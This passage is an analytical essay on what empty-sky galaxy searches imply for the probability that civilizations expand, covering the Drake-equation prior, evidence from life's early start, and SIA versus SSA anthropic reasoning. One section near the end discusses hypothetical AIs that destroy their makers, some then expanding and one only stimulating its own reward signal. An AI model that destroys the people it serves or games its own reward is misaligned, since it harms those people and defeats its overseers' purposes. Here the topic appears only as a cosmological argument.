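A galaxy fills with collectors only if a civilization arises there and then expands. Searches of other galaxies limit the product of the probabilities of these two steps, but they can't measure the expansion probability on its own, because a galaxy without collectors could mean that either step failed. Estimates of which step is more likely to have failed depend mostly on the probabilities assigned to each before the searches.

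### A limit on a product

Let *n* be the average number of civilizations per galaxy that reach humanity's stage early enough for us to see what they did next, and let *q* be the probability that such a civilization expands. The average number of expanders per galaxy is then *nq*. Wright and colleagues searched roughly 100,000 galaxies and found none that turns more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. If expanders appear at random, the chance that a search of 100,000 galaxies finds none is e^(−100,000*nq*).

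The chance falls to 5 percent when *nq* is about 0.00003. So every galaxy might produce one civilization, with fewer than one in 33,000 of them expanding, or every civilization might expand, with fewer than one galaxy in 33,000 producing any. The search can't distinguish between these possibilities.

We then need a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of *n* before the search. Nobody knows even roughly how large *n* is, so a log-uniform prior, which gives each tenfold range the same weight, is common. *Bayesian approach to SETI* (2018) uses one for the number of civilizations sending radio signals and multiplies it by the same kind of exponential term to account for past searches that detected no signals.

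With a log-uniform prior between n₁ and n₂, the overall chance of finding nothing is:

P(nothing | q) = (1 / ln(n₂/n₁)) × ∫ e^(−100,000nq) dn/n, taken from n₁ to n₂

The table compares *q* = 1, where every civilization expands, with *q* = 0.001, where one in a thousand does. The highest value of *n* stays at 100 per galaxy, and only the lowest value changes. The numbers are illustrative and assume that every expander fills its galaxy in a way the search would detect.

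| Lowest *n* considered | Chance of finding nothing if *q* = 1 | If *q* = 0.001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 67% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 40% | 65% | 1.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 47% | 4.7 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00003% | 29% | about a million |
| 10⁻² | practically zero | 2.4% | practically unlimited |

Someone who uses the first prior and starts out undecided between the two values of *q* should drop only from 50 to 45 percent confidence in *q* = 1. Given the same observations of galaxies, someone who uses the last prior has to give up *q* = 1 altogether.

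The switch happens around one civilization per 100,000 galaxies, because below that level the search would probably find nothing even if every civilization expanded (*q* = 1). The same threshold can be used with priors of other shapes. If 30 percent of the prior lies well below it, finding nothing had at least about a 30 percent chance under *q* = 1, so the result can't raise the odds of any rival explanation relative to *q* = 1 by more than a factor of about 3.3. If only 1 percent lies there, the factor could be as high as 100.

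Searching more galaxies would help little. If a search a million times larger, covering about 100 billion galaxies, also found nothing, the ratio under the broadest prior would rise only from 1.2 to 1.3. Learning that *n* can't be tiny would help far more.

### The more uncertain factor changes more

The same calculation works when *q* is also uncertain. If *n* could be anywhere from 10⁻²⁰ to 100 and *q* anywhere from 0.001 to 1, both log-uniform, a search that finds nothing lowers the typical value (geometric mean) of *n* by a factor of about 700 and that of *q* by about 10 percent. If *q* is instead the more uncertain quantity, ranging from 10⁻²⁰ to 1 while *n* ranges from 0.01 to 100, the typical value of *q* falls by a factor of about 370 and that of *n* by about a fifth.

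The evidence mostly changes the estimate of the factor with the widest prior range. Much of that range lies below the limit, so the evidence only has to remove its top end. Any value in a narrow range has to combine with a low value of the other factor, so the values in the narrow range remain about as plausible as they were.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the chosen ranges. Anyone using a model with enormous uncertainty about biology and little about behaviour will always conclude that biology explains the empty sky.

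### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, examines the uncertainty in the Drake equation. The astronomer Frank Drake wrote the equation in 1961 to estimate *N*, the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that we could detect at any one time, by multiplying seven factors. People usually put in one best guess for each factor, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that this hides how uncertain the answer is. They gave each factor a range instead, drew values at random many times, and looked at the spread of results.

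| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Suitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of suitable planets where life starts | see below |
| Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years that a detectable civilization lasts | 100 to 10 billion |

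The model gives six of the factors log-uniform distributions. For the rate at which life starts, it uses a distribution with a median of one origin per suitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. As a result, life starts on most suitable planets about half the time and is otherwise rare, often by dozens of powers of ten.

Those rare cases dominate the result. If life started on every suitable planet and the other factors took their middle values, the Galaxy would have about 3,000 detectable civilizations. For us to be alone in the observable universe, which in the model means *N* below 10⁻¹⁰, life would have to start on fewer than about one in 30 trillion suitable planets. That fraction is 13 or 14 powers of ten below the prior's median, well within its standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

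The average *N* is 27 million, while the median is 0.32. The model gives a 52 percent chance that *N* is below 1 and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues also drew each factor from published estimates, which are narrower and probably too optimistic, and the chances were still 30 and 10 percent. They argue that an empty sky isn't a paradox if it was this likely from the start.

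They then updated the model on several observations:

| Observation | *N* below 1 | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No Type III civilization in the G-HAT search | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Nearly all of the change from the G-HAT update is in the estimate of how often life starts. The median share of suitable planets with life drops from 0.64 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, while the median lifetime of a civilization drops only from 1 million to 900,000 years. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the Great Filter is probably in the past, and that the absence of visible aliens is very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out.

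### What went into the updates

The G-HAT update relies on two assumed numbers. One is a 50 percent chance that Type III civilizations are possible at all, and the other is a 1 percent chance that a given civilization becomes one if they are. The paper prints the chance of finding nothing in *K* galaxies as:

1 − P(possible) × (1 − (1 − P(success))ᴷ)

This formula can't have produced the results, because it doesn't contain *N*. With *K* at 100,000, it comes to one half whether civilizations are common or rare, so it would leave the 52 percent unchanged. Replacing the exponent *K* with *NK*, the total number of civilizations in the surveyed galaxies, seems to fix the problem. The new formula gives the paper's 54 percent only if about 41 percent of the prior lies below the level the search could detect. That 41 percent also gives the paper's 66 percent and its fall in the average *N* from 27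 million to 19 million.

The printed settlement formula has a similar fault. Its second term keeps the probability of an unsettled Galaxy above two-thirds no matter how many civilizations there are, and observing something that probable could not raise a probability from 52 percent to 99.6 percent. The first term alone, the probability that no civilization arose early enough to settle the Galaxy, behaves as the published result requires.

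The corrected G-HAT formula also lowers the probability that Type III civilizations are possible, which the paper doesn't highlight. The search had about a 41 percent chance of finding nothing if they are possible and a 100 percent chance if they are impossible, so the probability that they are possible should fall from 50 percent to about 29 percent. This substantially weakens the expansion claim, even in a model with a very broad prior for life.

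The settlement update tests expansion even less directly. It assumes that any detectable civilization with enough time would have settled the Galaxy permanently, which sets *q* close to 1 for those civilizations. Under that assumption, an unsettled Galaxy can only mean that civilizations are rare, so the 99.6 percent figure applies only if one already accepts that civilizations expand. The update also does not account for the observer selection effect that weakens Fact A. That effect matters much less for the distant galaxies in the G-HAT search.

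Still, the settlement figures show how surprising an unsettled Galaxy should be. Given this prior and this model of settlement, observing that the Galaxy is unsettled raises the probability that we are alone in the observable universe from 38 to 85 percent. This implies that the observation, the most dramatic of the four, had about a 45 percent chance beforehand. It would therefore favor a rival theory on which nobody ever settles a galaxy by a factor of about 2.2.

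### Alone now, or alone ever

Other civilizations may have preceded humanity in the Galaxy even if *N* is below 1. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos 2020) gives an example in which a new civilization appears every 10 million years and lasts for 2 million. At a random moment there is a 20 percent chance that one exists, so *N* is 0.2. Each would find the Galaxy empty, although many others had come before it.

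The expansion claim depends on how many civilizations have ever existed. At Prantzos's rate, the Galaxy would have produced about 1,000 civilizations in 10 billion years. If each had a 1 percent chance of expanding permanently, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. The absence of expansion can therefore be strong evidence that civilizations rarely expand, even if *N*, the number existing now, is below 1.

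Using *N* in the G-HAT update therefore understates how many chances there were. If civilizations last a million years, a galaxy has about 10,000 past civilizations for every one that exists at a given time. That would matter a great deal with a narrow prior, but four powers of ten make little difference to a prior that spans 50 or more.

Prantzos argues that lifetime is the most important factor in the Drake equation, because the volume a civilization can reach grows with the cube of the time it has. In his model, civilizations expand as spheres, and each disappears with all its colonies at the end of its lifetime. The Galaxy can then look empty because civilizations are rare, expand slowly or die out quickly. The last explanation requires every colony to die with its civilization, which becomes harder to believe as the colonies move further apart. The claim that advanced agents expand would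 be easier to defend if colonies usually outlived the civilization that founded them, but then some colonies should still be here unless civilizations are rare.

### Why rare expansion could hardly take the blame

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* is weak in the narrow range it allows for behaviour. The share of intelligent species that become detectable varies from 0.01 to 1, only two powers of ten, while the estimate for the start of life has a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Because new evidence shifts the most uncertain factor most, the absence of visible aliens was bound to change mainly the estimate for the start of life. Sandberg and colleagues concede that their conclusion could change if the detectable share turned out to be radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about the earlier factors shrank to less than about seven powers of ten.

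The range of plausible probabilities should arguably be narrower for expansion than for the origin of life. Life might need dozens of unlikely chemical coincidences to start, and nothing obvious prevents the probability from being 10⁻³⁰. It is harder to see why only one civilization in 10³⁰ would expand. By Hart's argument about alien tastes, a few in every thousand or million should choose to.

But an obstacle that stops every civilization, such as ships that can't survive the journey, could by itself reduce *q* to practically zero. A sensible prior for *q* might then put some probability at zero, in case such an obstacle exists, and spread the rest between, say, 0.01 and 1, in case it doesn't. The 50 percent chance that Type III civilizations are impossible is an example of probability placed at zero, though Sandberg and colleagues don't ask how the search should change that percentage.

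The inference is simpler if the prior has a lump of probability at *q* = 0. Suppose *q* = 1 and *q* = 0 are equally likely and *n* has the broadest prior in the first table. The search then had a 67 percent chance of finding nothing if *q* = 1 and was certain to find nothing if *q* = 0, so its empty result lowers confidence in *q* = 1 from 50 to 40 percent. If *n* is confined to values above 0.01, that confidence falls to practically zero. The result depends on how plausible a universal obstacle was before the search and how much of the prior for *n* lies below the search's threshold, and hardly at all on the width of *q*'s own range.

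### How broad should the prior on life be?

Critics of the broad prior object that its standard deviation of 50 powers of ten was not measured, and that the paper defends it largely by calculating how long molecules would take to fall into a useful arrangement by chance. Catalysts in early chemistry might have made that process much faster. Critics also object that the equation is lopsided. A share can't exceed 1 but can be as small as one likes, so any added uncertainty makes an empty universe more probable. Even the discovery of a new route to life could have this effect if a modeller treated it as another source of uncertainty.

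One critic reran the model assuming that life starts on 1 to 100 percent of suitable planets, with slightly more optimistic values for some other factors. The chance that we are alone fell to 6 percent for the Galaxy and to practically zero for the observable universe.

The complaint about lopsidedness is partly right. A new route to life should raise the whole range of estimates, and a model that only extended the range downwards would be wrong. But a modest increase wouldn't be enough to support the optimists' view. Sandberg and colleagues report that raising the median by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference, because the tail of low estimates extends much further than that. Ruling out that tail would require positive evidence that life can't be extremely rare.

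If life and intelligence are as common as this critic thinks, most galaxies have had civilizations, and the searches are very strong evidence that those civilizations don't fill their galaxies with warm collectors. Anyone who rejects the broad prior should therefore be much more doubtful about the expansion claim.

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a broad prior by a different route, treating inhabited worlds as a population with births and deaths. The share of worlds that are occupied depends on the ratio of the birth rate to the death rate, rising along an S-shaped curve from near zero when the ratio is small to near 100 percent when it is large. In the simplest version, the share is between 10 and 90 percent only when the ratio is between 1/9 and 9, a range of just under two powers of ten. If the ratio were equally likely to fall anywhere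 across 20 powers of ten centred on 1, the chance of a share between 10 and 90 percent would be less than 10 percent.

Since the universe doesn't look full, Kipping and Lewis think optimists can only hope for a finely tuned middle value. Their argument makes it hard to justify a prior that confines *n* to a few powers of ten. It doesn't show whether life, intelligence or expanding civilizations are what rarely arises, because observations of the sky constrain only how many worlds look occupied.

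*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) uses an even broader prior, which spreads the weight evenly over ln(1 − ln P), where P is the chance that intelligence evolves at a suitable site. Equal steps on this scale take P from 1 to about 0.18, then to about 0.002, 5 × 10⁻⁹, 5 × 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻⁶⁴. Lacki uses this scale because nobody knows how many conditions intelligence requires, and each extra condition multiplies the probability by another fraction. The prior includes extremely small values while still giving weight to ordinary ones. Lacki finds that it leans towards our being isolated but doesn't justify confidence that we are.

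### Evidence from the early Earth

The best available evidence against the long tail is that life on Earth started early. If life usually took trillions of years to appear, its appearance here within a few hundred million years would be odd. In *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, Brewer (2008) reviews an earlier estimate that, with 95 percent probability, the chance of life starting is above 13 percent. Brewer considers the early start some evidence that life is common, but far from conclusive and still compatible with life having begun only once in the universe.

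A selection effect makes it hard to infer how common life is from its early start on Earth. Evolution took nearly 4 billion years to go from the first cells to humans. If it always takes about that long, observers can exist only on planets where life began early, however rarely life begins.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculate how strongly life's early start on Earth suggests that life starts easily, given that observers need time to evolve. Let Δt₁ be the time between the Earth becoming suitable for life and the first evidence of life, and Δt₂ the longest delay that would still have left time for observers to evolve by now. If life starts easily, it will almost certainly start within Δt₁. If it hardly ever starts, then on the planets where it starts in time for observers, it is equally likely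 to start at any point in Δt₂, so the chance that it starts within Δt₁ is Δt₁/Δt₂. The early start therefore favours easy life over very rare life by a factor of Δt₂/Δt₁.

With a Δt₁ of 0.2 billion years and a Δt₂ of 3 billion, the factor is 15. With more cautious values of 0.8 and 0.9 billion, it is only 1.1. The factor is the same for every very small rate, so the evidence lowers the probability of all such rates by the same proportion and doesn't help distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in 10⁵⁰. Spiegel and Turner conclude that the choice of prior largely determines the answer.

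Later work has raised the factor. The astronomer David Kipping derived a minimum for it that holds however slowly intelligence usually evolves. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) puts this minimum at 3 to 1 based on early microfossils, or 9 to 1 based on more doubtful chemical traces. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping 2025) raises it to 13 to 1, using a genetic estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. For recent estimates of when life began, the minimum is T/(2t), where T is how long the Earth can support life, about 5.3 billion years, and t is how long life took to appear, about 0.2 billion years by the genetic estimate.

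Kipping cautions that the 4.2-billion-year date is a recent estimate that might not hold up, and that planets like the early Earth might be rare. The second caveat matters less for Sandberg and colleagues' model than it may seem, because the model has a separate factor for suitable planets. A more serious limit is that the 13-to-1 factor is modest compared with a prior that spans dozens of powers of ten.

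Even so, by a rough calculation, adding this single date from genetics to the model cuts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38 percent to about 5 percent. Finding no Type III civilizations in 100,000 galaxies then becomes much more surprising, and it lowers the probability that they are possible from 50 percent to about 6 percent, compared with 29 percent without the date. Their absence could then be evidence mostly that expansion is rare, rather than that life is rare.

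That result depends on the model's narrow range for intelligence, from 0.001 to 1. Sandberg has said that this range was a simplification and that the uncertainty about intelligence could also span around a hundred powers of ten. Some genetic systems might be stable enough for simple life but too rigid to evolve much further. With a range that wide, the absence of visible megastructures would mainly lower the estimate for intelligence, even if life were common, and would only slightly weaken the claim that advanced agents expand.

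*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tries to remove the selection effect. It argues that we should assess the evidence from a standpoint before life began, when we could treat the Earth as a typical lifeless planet. On that basis it finds evidence of more than 10 to 1 that life usually starts quickly. But the two sides disagree about whether the Earth counts as typical, since nobody does this calculation on the planets that stayed lifeless. Rules such as the Self-Indication Assumption give a more explicit way to count one's own existence as evidence.

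### If the searches could not have worked

All these calculations assume that the search would have detected an expander. Sandberg and colleagues show that the two ways this assumption can fail have very different effects.

In one, each expander has a separate chance of escaping notice. One might use cold radiators, for instance, while another sits in a very dusty galaxy. A large sample compensates well for this. If 99 percent of expanders escaped for unrelated reasons, 100,000 galaxies would still provide the equivalent of 1,000 good tests, and the limit on *nq* would rise from 0.00003 to 0.003.

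In the other, a single cause hides them all. If the probability of such a systematic failure is *s*, the chance of finding nothing becomes:

s + (1 − s)e^(−100,000nq)

This never falls below *s*, however many galaxies astronomers search. Suppose *s* is 10 percent, which matches the 90 percent confidence in premises 3 and 4 used in the opening example. The search can then raise the odds of a rival explanation relative to *q* = 1 by at most a factor of 10. In the last row of the first table, the ratio favoring *q* = 0.001 over *q* = 1, which was practically unlimited, falls to 1.2.

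Sandberg and colleagues describe the result as a blend of the prior and the answer a perfect search would give. That's correct as long as the weights change too, because finding nothing is evidence of a systematic failure, and stronger evidence the more surprising it is. With the broadest prior and *q* = 1, the probability of a failure rises only from 10 to 14 percent. For someone certain that *q* is 1 and that *n* is at least 0.01, it rises to almost 100 percent, because nothing else could explain the result.

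A small chance of failure, *s*, therefore weakens the evidence against the expansion claim most when that evidence would otherwise be strongest. How small *s* should be depends on the physics of waste heat, especially on how plausible it is that every expander would use very cold radiators.

### Discoveries that would shift the blame

Finding life that arose independently of ours would do more than any new galaxy survey to make the absence of visible megastructures informative about whether advanced agents expand. Spiegel and Turner note that a single case, on Earth, elsewhere in the Solar System or around another star, would be much stronger evidence that life is not extremely rare than the early start of life here. If life had started twice around one star, we could nearly rule out very low probabilities of life starting.

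Life found elsewhere would count as a second origin only if it arose independently of ours. Meteorites could have carried microbes between Mars and the Earth, so Martian life with the same genetic code as ours might not qualify. Transfer between stars is less of a concern. Kipping estimates that an object from another star system hits the Earth only about once every 200 million years, so nearly all such objects would have to carry life for one to have seeded the Earth in time.

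Finding only microbes might just shift the explanation for the absence of visible megastructures to the next uncertain step. If complex cells or intelligence could be as improbable as the start of life once seemed, the discovery would mostly change the estimates for those steps. Finding independent complex life would change the estimate of *q* much more, because fewer steps would remain between that life and humanity's stage.

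Evidence of other civilizations would bear on *q* most directly. Ruins or other traces of extinct civilizations would suggest that *q* is low because few civilizations survive, but it could still be true that any advanced agent that did survive would expand. An old, capable civilization that had stayed around one star would be a counterexample to the expansion claim. Several of them, found independently, would be hard to dismiss as exceptions.

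## What our own existence adds to the inference

Humanity is the only known civilization at its stage, and it arose in a part of space that no expander had taken over. Philosophers disagree about whether this is evidence that such civilizations are common. If it is, as one popular view holds, then a high expansion probability, *q*, is much harder to believe, and surveys of the sky are almost useless for estimating *q*.

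### Two ways to count yourself

The wiki entry *Self-Indication Assumption* uses a coin flip to illustrate the problem. If the coin lands heads, one observer is created, and if it lands tails, two are. Given that you exist, how likely is tails?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. If a fair coin toss creates one observer on heads and two on tails, someone exists either way, so your existence is no evidence about the result and the probability of tails stays at one half. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all possible observers, weighted by how probable each one is. The coin toss has three equally probable possible observers, two of whom exist only if it lands tails, so the probability of tails rises to two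 thirds.

Now suppose you learn that you came first, which was certain on heads and half likely on tails. Your probability for heads rises to two thirds under SSA and returns to one half under SIA. The SSA result is a small version of the doomsday argument, which holds that we should expect humanity to end sooner than we otherwise would, because living this early in history is more likely if few people come later. Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, reports having met over a hundred objections to it, many of which contradict one another. SIA avoids the argument because the extra weight it gives to larger populations exactly cancels the lower probability of being early in them.

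*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden 2019) applies both rules to civilizations. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. If one star in 10¹⁰ produced a civilization, there would be a trillion civilizations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way by now if travel between galaxies is possible. An unoccupied Galaxy therefore rules out that rate. Rates of one in 10²⁰ and one in 10³⁰ both fit an unoccupied Galaxy fairly well. A large enough universe would contain a civilization like ours at either rate, so on Finnveden's version of SSA our existence doesn't help us choose between them. On SIA, our existence favours the higher rate by ten billion to one.

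SIA therefore points to the most crowded universe in which we could still have appeared. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) likewise finds that SIA favours a high appearance rate for expanders.

### From counting civilizations to a lower q

Olson and Ord work out what this implies for *q* and for the speed of expansion, *v*. They use Olson's model of expanding spheres, in which the unoccupied share of space is e^(−rqv³s). Here *r* is the rate at which civilizations at humanity's stage appear, so *rq* replaces the earlier α, and *s* is still about 1,268.

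1. **Count the civilizations like ours.** The number that appear today in unoccupied space is proportional to *r* × e^(−rqv³s). SIA multiplies the prior probability of each combination of *r*, *q* and *v* by this number.
2. **Choose a prior for *r*.** Olson and Ord use a log-uniform one and suggest rates anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰. Such a prior is proportional to 1/*r*, which cancels the *r* from step 1.
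3. **Add up all the values of *r*.** What remains is the integral of e^(−rqv³s) over *r*, which comes to 1/(qv³s) if the range is wide enough.

Since *s* is the same for every combination, it drops out, and each prior changes separately:

P(q) → P(q)/q  and  P(v) → P(v)/v³

(Both then need rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.) This is because, if half as large a share of civilizations expands, twice as many can arise before expanders leave no room for more. If expanders move at half the speed, each takes up an eighth as much volume, so eight times as many civilizations can arise.

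Suppose someone gives equal credence to *q* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.01. Dividing each credence of 0.5 by its *q* gives weights of about 0.56 and 50, so the credence in *q* = 0.01 rises to about 99 percent. The effect is stronger for speed, where equal credence in expansion at 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light becomes 99.9 percent credence in the slower speed.

The range for *r* has to extend well below 0.001 civilizations per cubic billion light-years per billion years. If *q* could be as low as one in 10,000 and *v* as low as 0.1, it also has to extend well above 10,000. A rate of 10,000 is only about one civilization per 25 large galaxies per billion years.

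The formula divides by zero at *q* = 0, which matters because a universal obstacle to expansion should get some prior probability. With no expanders to crowd others out, the weight depends on the highest value of *r* that the prior allows. If *r* is capped at one civilization per large galaxy per billion years, and expansion would otherwise proceed at half the speed of light, SIA favours *q* = 0 over *q* = 1 by a factor of about 38 million. Someone who began with a one-in-a-thousand credence that intergalactic expansion is impossible, and otherwise expected every civilization to expand, would end up almost certain that it is impossible. Finnveden leaves such cases out of his main analysis, reasoning that humanity's plans to colonize the universe don't matter if nobody can do it.

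### Why an empty survey leaves q alone

Olson and Ord then ask what happens if astronomers search for expanding civilizations and find none. Let *f* be the share of the visible expanders that the survey would detect. The chance of finding none is e^(−f·rq(1−v³)s). Multiplying this into the earlier expression and adding up over *r* again gives:

P(q) → P(q)/q  and  P(v) → P(v)/(v³ + f(1 − v³))

The survey does not change the estimate of *q*. It moves the estimate of *v* back towards the prior, and a perfect survey (*f* = 1) moves it all the way back. For someone initially undecided between 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light, the estimate of *v* depends on the survey's quality as follows.

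| Share of visible expanders the survey would detect | Credence in the slower speed after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

Olson and Ord don't estimate where existing data belong in this table. Surveys to date have covered so little of the universe that the top rows seem most realistic.

Under SIA and this prior, the chance that a perfect survey finds nothing is v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That chance is 73 percent at v = 0.9 but only 0.1 percent at v = 0.1, because slow expanders are visible for a long time before they arrive and SIA predicts many of them. An empty sky therefore favours fast expansion by just enough to cancel the earlier shift.

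Under SIA, the chance of a given survey result doesn't depend on *q*. The result depends only on the number of expanders, which depends on *r* multiplied by *q*. Because a higher *q* already implies a lower *r* under SIA, the predicted number of expanders is the same for any *q*. Even a survey that found several expanders would leave our estimate of *q* unchanged, since a higher *r* would explain them equally well for any *q*.

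This result holds only if *r* is almost completely uncertain and independent of *q*. If biologists showed that civilizations must be common, a low *r* could no longer offset a high *q*, and a survey that found nothing would be direct evidence against high values of *q*, as it is for narrow priors without SIA. *r* and *q* might also be linked. For example, frequent sterilizing explosions in a galaxy could both reduce the number of civilizations and worsen the odds for each of them.

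### Survival or willingness

Olson and Ord show that if *q* is the product of independent probabilities, such as the chance of surviving and the chance that a survivor chooses to expand, SIA divides the prior for each one by its value. They conclude that anyone who accepts SIA should worry more about every independent danger that all civilizations face, including extinction.

The convergence thesis concerns only willingness to expand, so how much a low *q* weakens it depends on how uncertain willingness was beforehand. Someone sure that at least half of all survivors would expand can lower their estimate of that share by a factor of two at most. If the same person thought the chance of survival might be anywhere from one in a million to nearly one, they would attribute almost all of the reduction in *q* to a lower chance of survival. A very low *q* would then be bad news for humanity but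 would provide very little evidence about what capable agents want.

SIA does count against the expansion claim for people who are less sure about civilizations' willingness to expand. A person might be 99 percent confident that nine in ten surviving civilizations expand, and give the other 1 percent to the possibility that only one in a hundred do. SIA would lower that 99 percent to about 52 percent.

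Hanson's *Beware future filters* (2010) suggests that failure to survive is a likelier explanation than a choice not to expand. He measures the Great Filter in powers of ten and supposes that a tenth of it still lies ahead. Humanity's chance of starting a visible wave of colonization would then be below 1 percent. Either humanity would have to be more than 99 percent likely to stop every would-be colonist forever, or it would have poor odds of surviving until it could send any. Permanent restraint on that scale is hard to arrange, which favours the second explanation. A third, harmless explanation is that expansion might be infeasible, for instance because the industry needed to keep a starship in repair is too large to fit inside one.

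If humanity launched its own expansion, the pessimism about *q* would disappear. A launch is 90 times as likely if *q* is 0.9 as if *q* is 0.01, which exactly reverses the shift in the earlier example. Olson and Ord point out that this evidence would come too late to help humanity through the danger.

### A filter ahead that can't be an expanding AI

Katja Grace had already reached a similar conclusion by a simpler route in *SIA doomsday* (2010), which compares possible worlds that differ in where the Great Filter lies. Hanson's *Very Bad News* (2010) describes her diagram, which shows three worlds with three planets each. The filter acts before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonization in the third. The first two worlds each have one planet at humanity's stage, and the third has three. SIA therefore raises the probability of the third world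 from one third to three fifths. With a thousand planets per world, the probability would be 1,000 out of 1,002.

Hanson already accepted SIA, partly because it defeats the ordinary doomsday argument. After seeing the diagram, he wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity's existence. SIA can't defeat this version of the argument, because a late filter means more civilizations reach humanity's stage.

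*SIA won't doom you* objects that the diagram ignores time. If humanity had appeared soon after the first stars, an empty sky would not be evidence of a filter, because nobody would have had time to expand. That is a fair objection to the diagram, but Olson and Ord's later model includes the age of the universe and the history of planet formation, and its result for *q* doesn't depend on either.

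Grace pointed out in 2010 that a filter ahead of humanity doesn't support the fear that advanced AI will destroy its makers. An AI that wiped out its makers and then gathered resources on a large scale would itself expand, so we should see it or have met it. For the purposes of *q*, such a civilization counts as one that expanded, even though its founders are dead.

*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis 2015) argues that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less likely they should consider it that expanding AI is the main danger. Someone who is confident that expanding AI is the usual fate of civilizations should conclude that few have ever reached humanity's stage. SIA strengthens the argument. It favours a universe where 1 percent of civilizations give way to an expanding AI over one where 90 percent do by 90 to one, assuming neither has other expanders.

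An AI could still be part of the filter if it destroyed its makers and then did not expand. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses AI alongside the idea that something halts technical civilizations within a few centuries of their emergence. A war fought with AI weapons might leave neither side able to leave its planet. Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, another version of Lewis's post, suggest an AI whose goals don't require outside resources, such as one that only stimulates its own reward signal. But this explains the empty sky only if nearly every AI that destroys its makers then fails to expand. According to the convergence thesis, most would expand, so people who fear AI because they accept that thesis can't use this reply.

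Another commenter proposes that expanding AIs are common but travel at nearly the speed of light. At 99.9 percent of light speed, one would cross the Galaxy only about a century behind its own light, so few civilizations would see it coming. But if such AIs were common, they would have filled most of space long ago, and most civilizations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than humanity. Under SIA, the shortage of civilizations like ours at this late date counts heavily against the proposal. Even if the proposal were right, AI would not be a filter, because it would have filled most of the universe rather than kept it empty.

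### How far to trust SIA

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, which they consider equally likely. One implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before the physicists run a simple experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Most people find this absurd. The calculation about a universal obstacle has the same form. It turns a small doubt about intergalactic travel into near certainty that such travel is impossible, without any study of engineering.

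Defenders of SIA reply that SSA is no more modest. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* makes this case by reversing the story. In the coin version, if tails creates a million people instead of two and you learn that you came first, SSA makes you almost certain that a fair coin landed heads, while SIA leaves you at one half. Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, also takes the philosopher's side. The reversed story shows that SSA has a similar problem, but it isn't a positive reason to believe SIA. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, judges the positive arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive.

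Olson and Ord suggest testing SIA and their model against the speeds that spacecraft can reach in practice. If both are right, the fastest practical spacecraft should be surprisingly slow, and projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aimed for a fifth of the speed of light, should run into unexpected trouble. If much higher speeds came to look practical, that would discredit the reasoning and the resulting pessimism about *q*. Failure to reach them would be ambiguous, since engineers could fail for many ordinary reasons. A good survey that found nothing would also weaken the prediction.

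Simulations also create a difficulty within SIA. Expanders with the resources of many galaxies could run detailed simulations of civilizations at humanity's stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* uses Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²⁹ simulated human lives per second. Devoting one part in 10¹⁷ of that capacity to such simulations for one second would match the number of people who will probably have lived before any expansion from Earth begins. If simulated people count as observers, most observers with experiences like ours may be simulated, and SIA favours worlds with many such observers.

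If each expander that grew out of a civilization like ours runs a fixed number of simulations of its own past, the number of observers like us is proportional to *q* × *r* × e^(−rqv³s). The extra *q* cancels the 1/*q* from the derivation, which removes the penalty on *q*. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues more generally that such simulations defeat Grace's conclusion. Someone who accepts SIA can avoid this result only by holding that such simulations are impossible, that expanders rarely run them, or that simulated people don't count as observers like us.

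### If SSA is right

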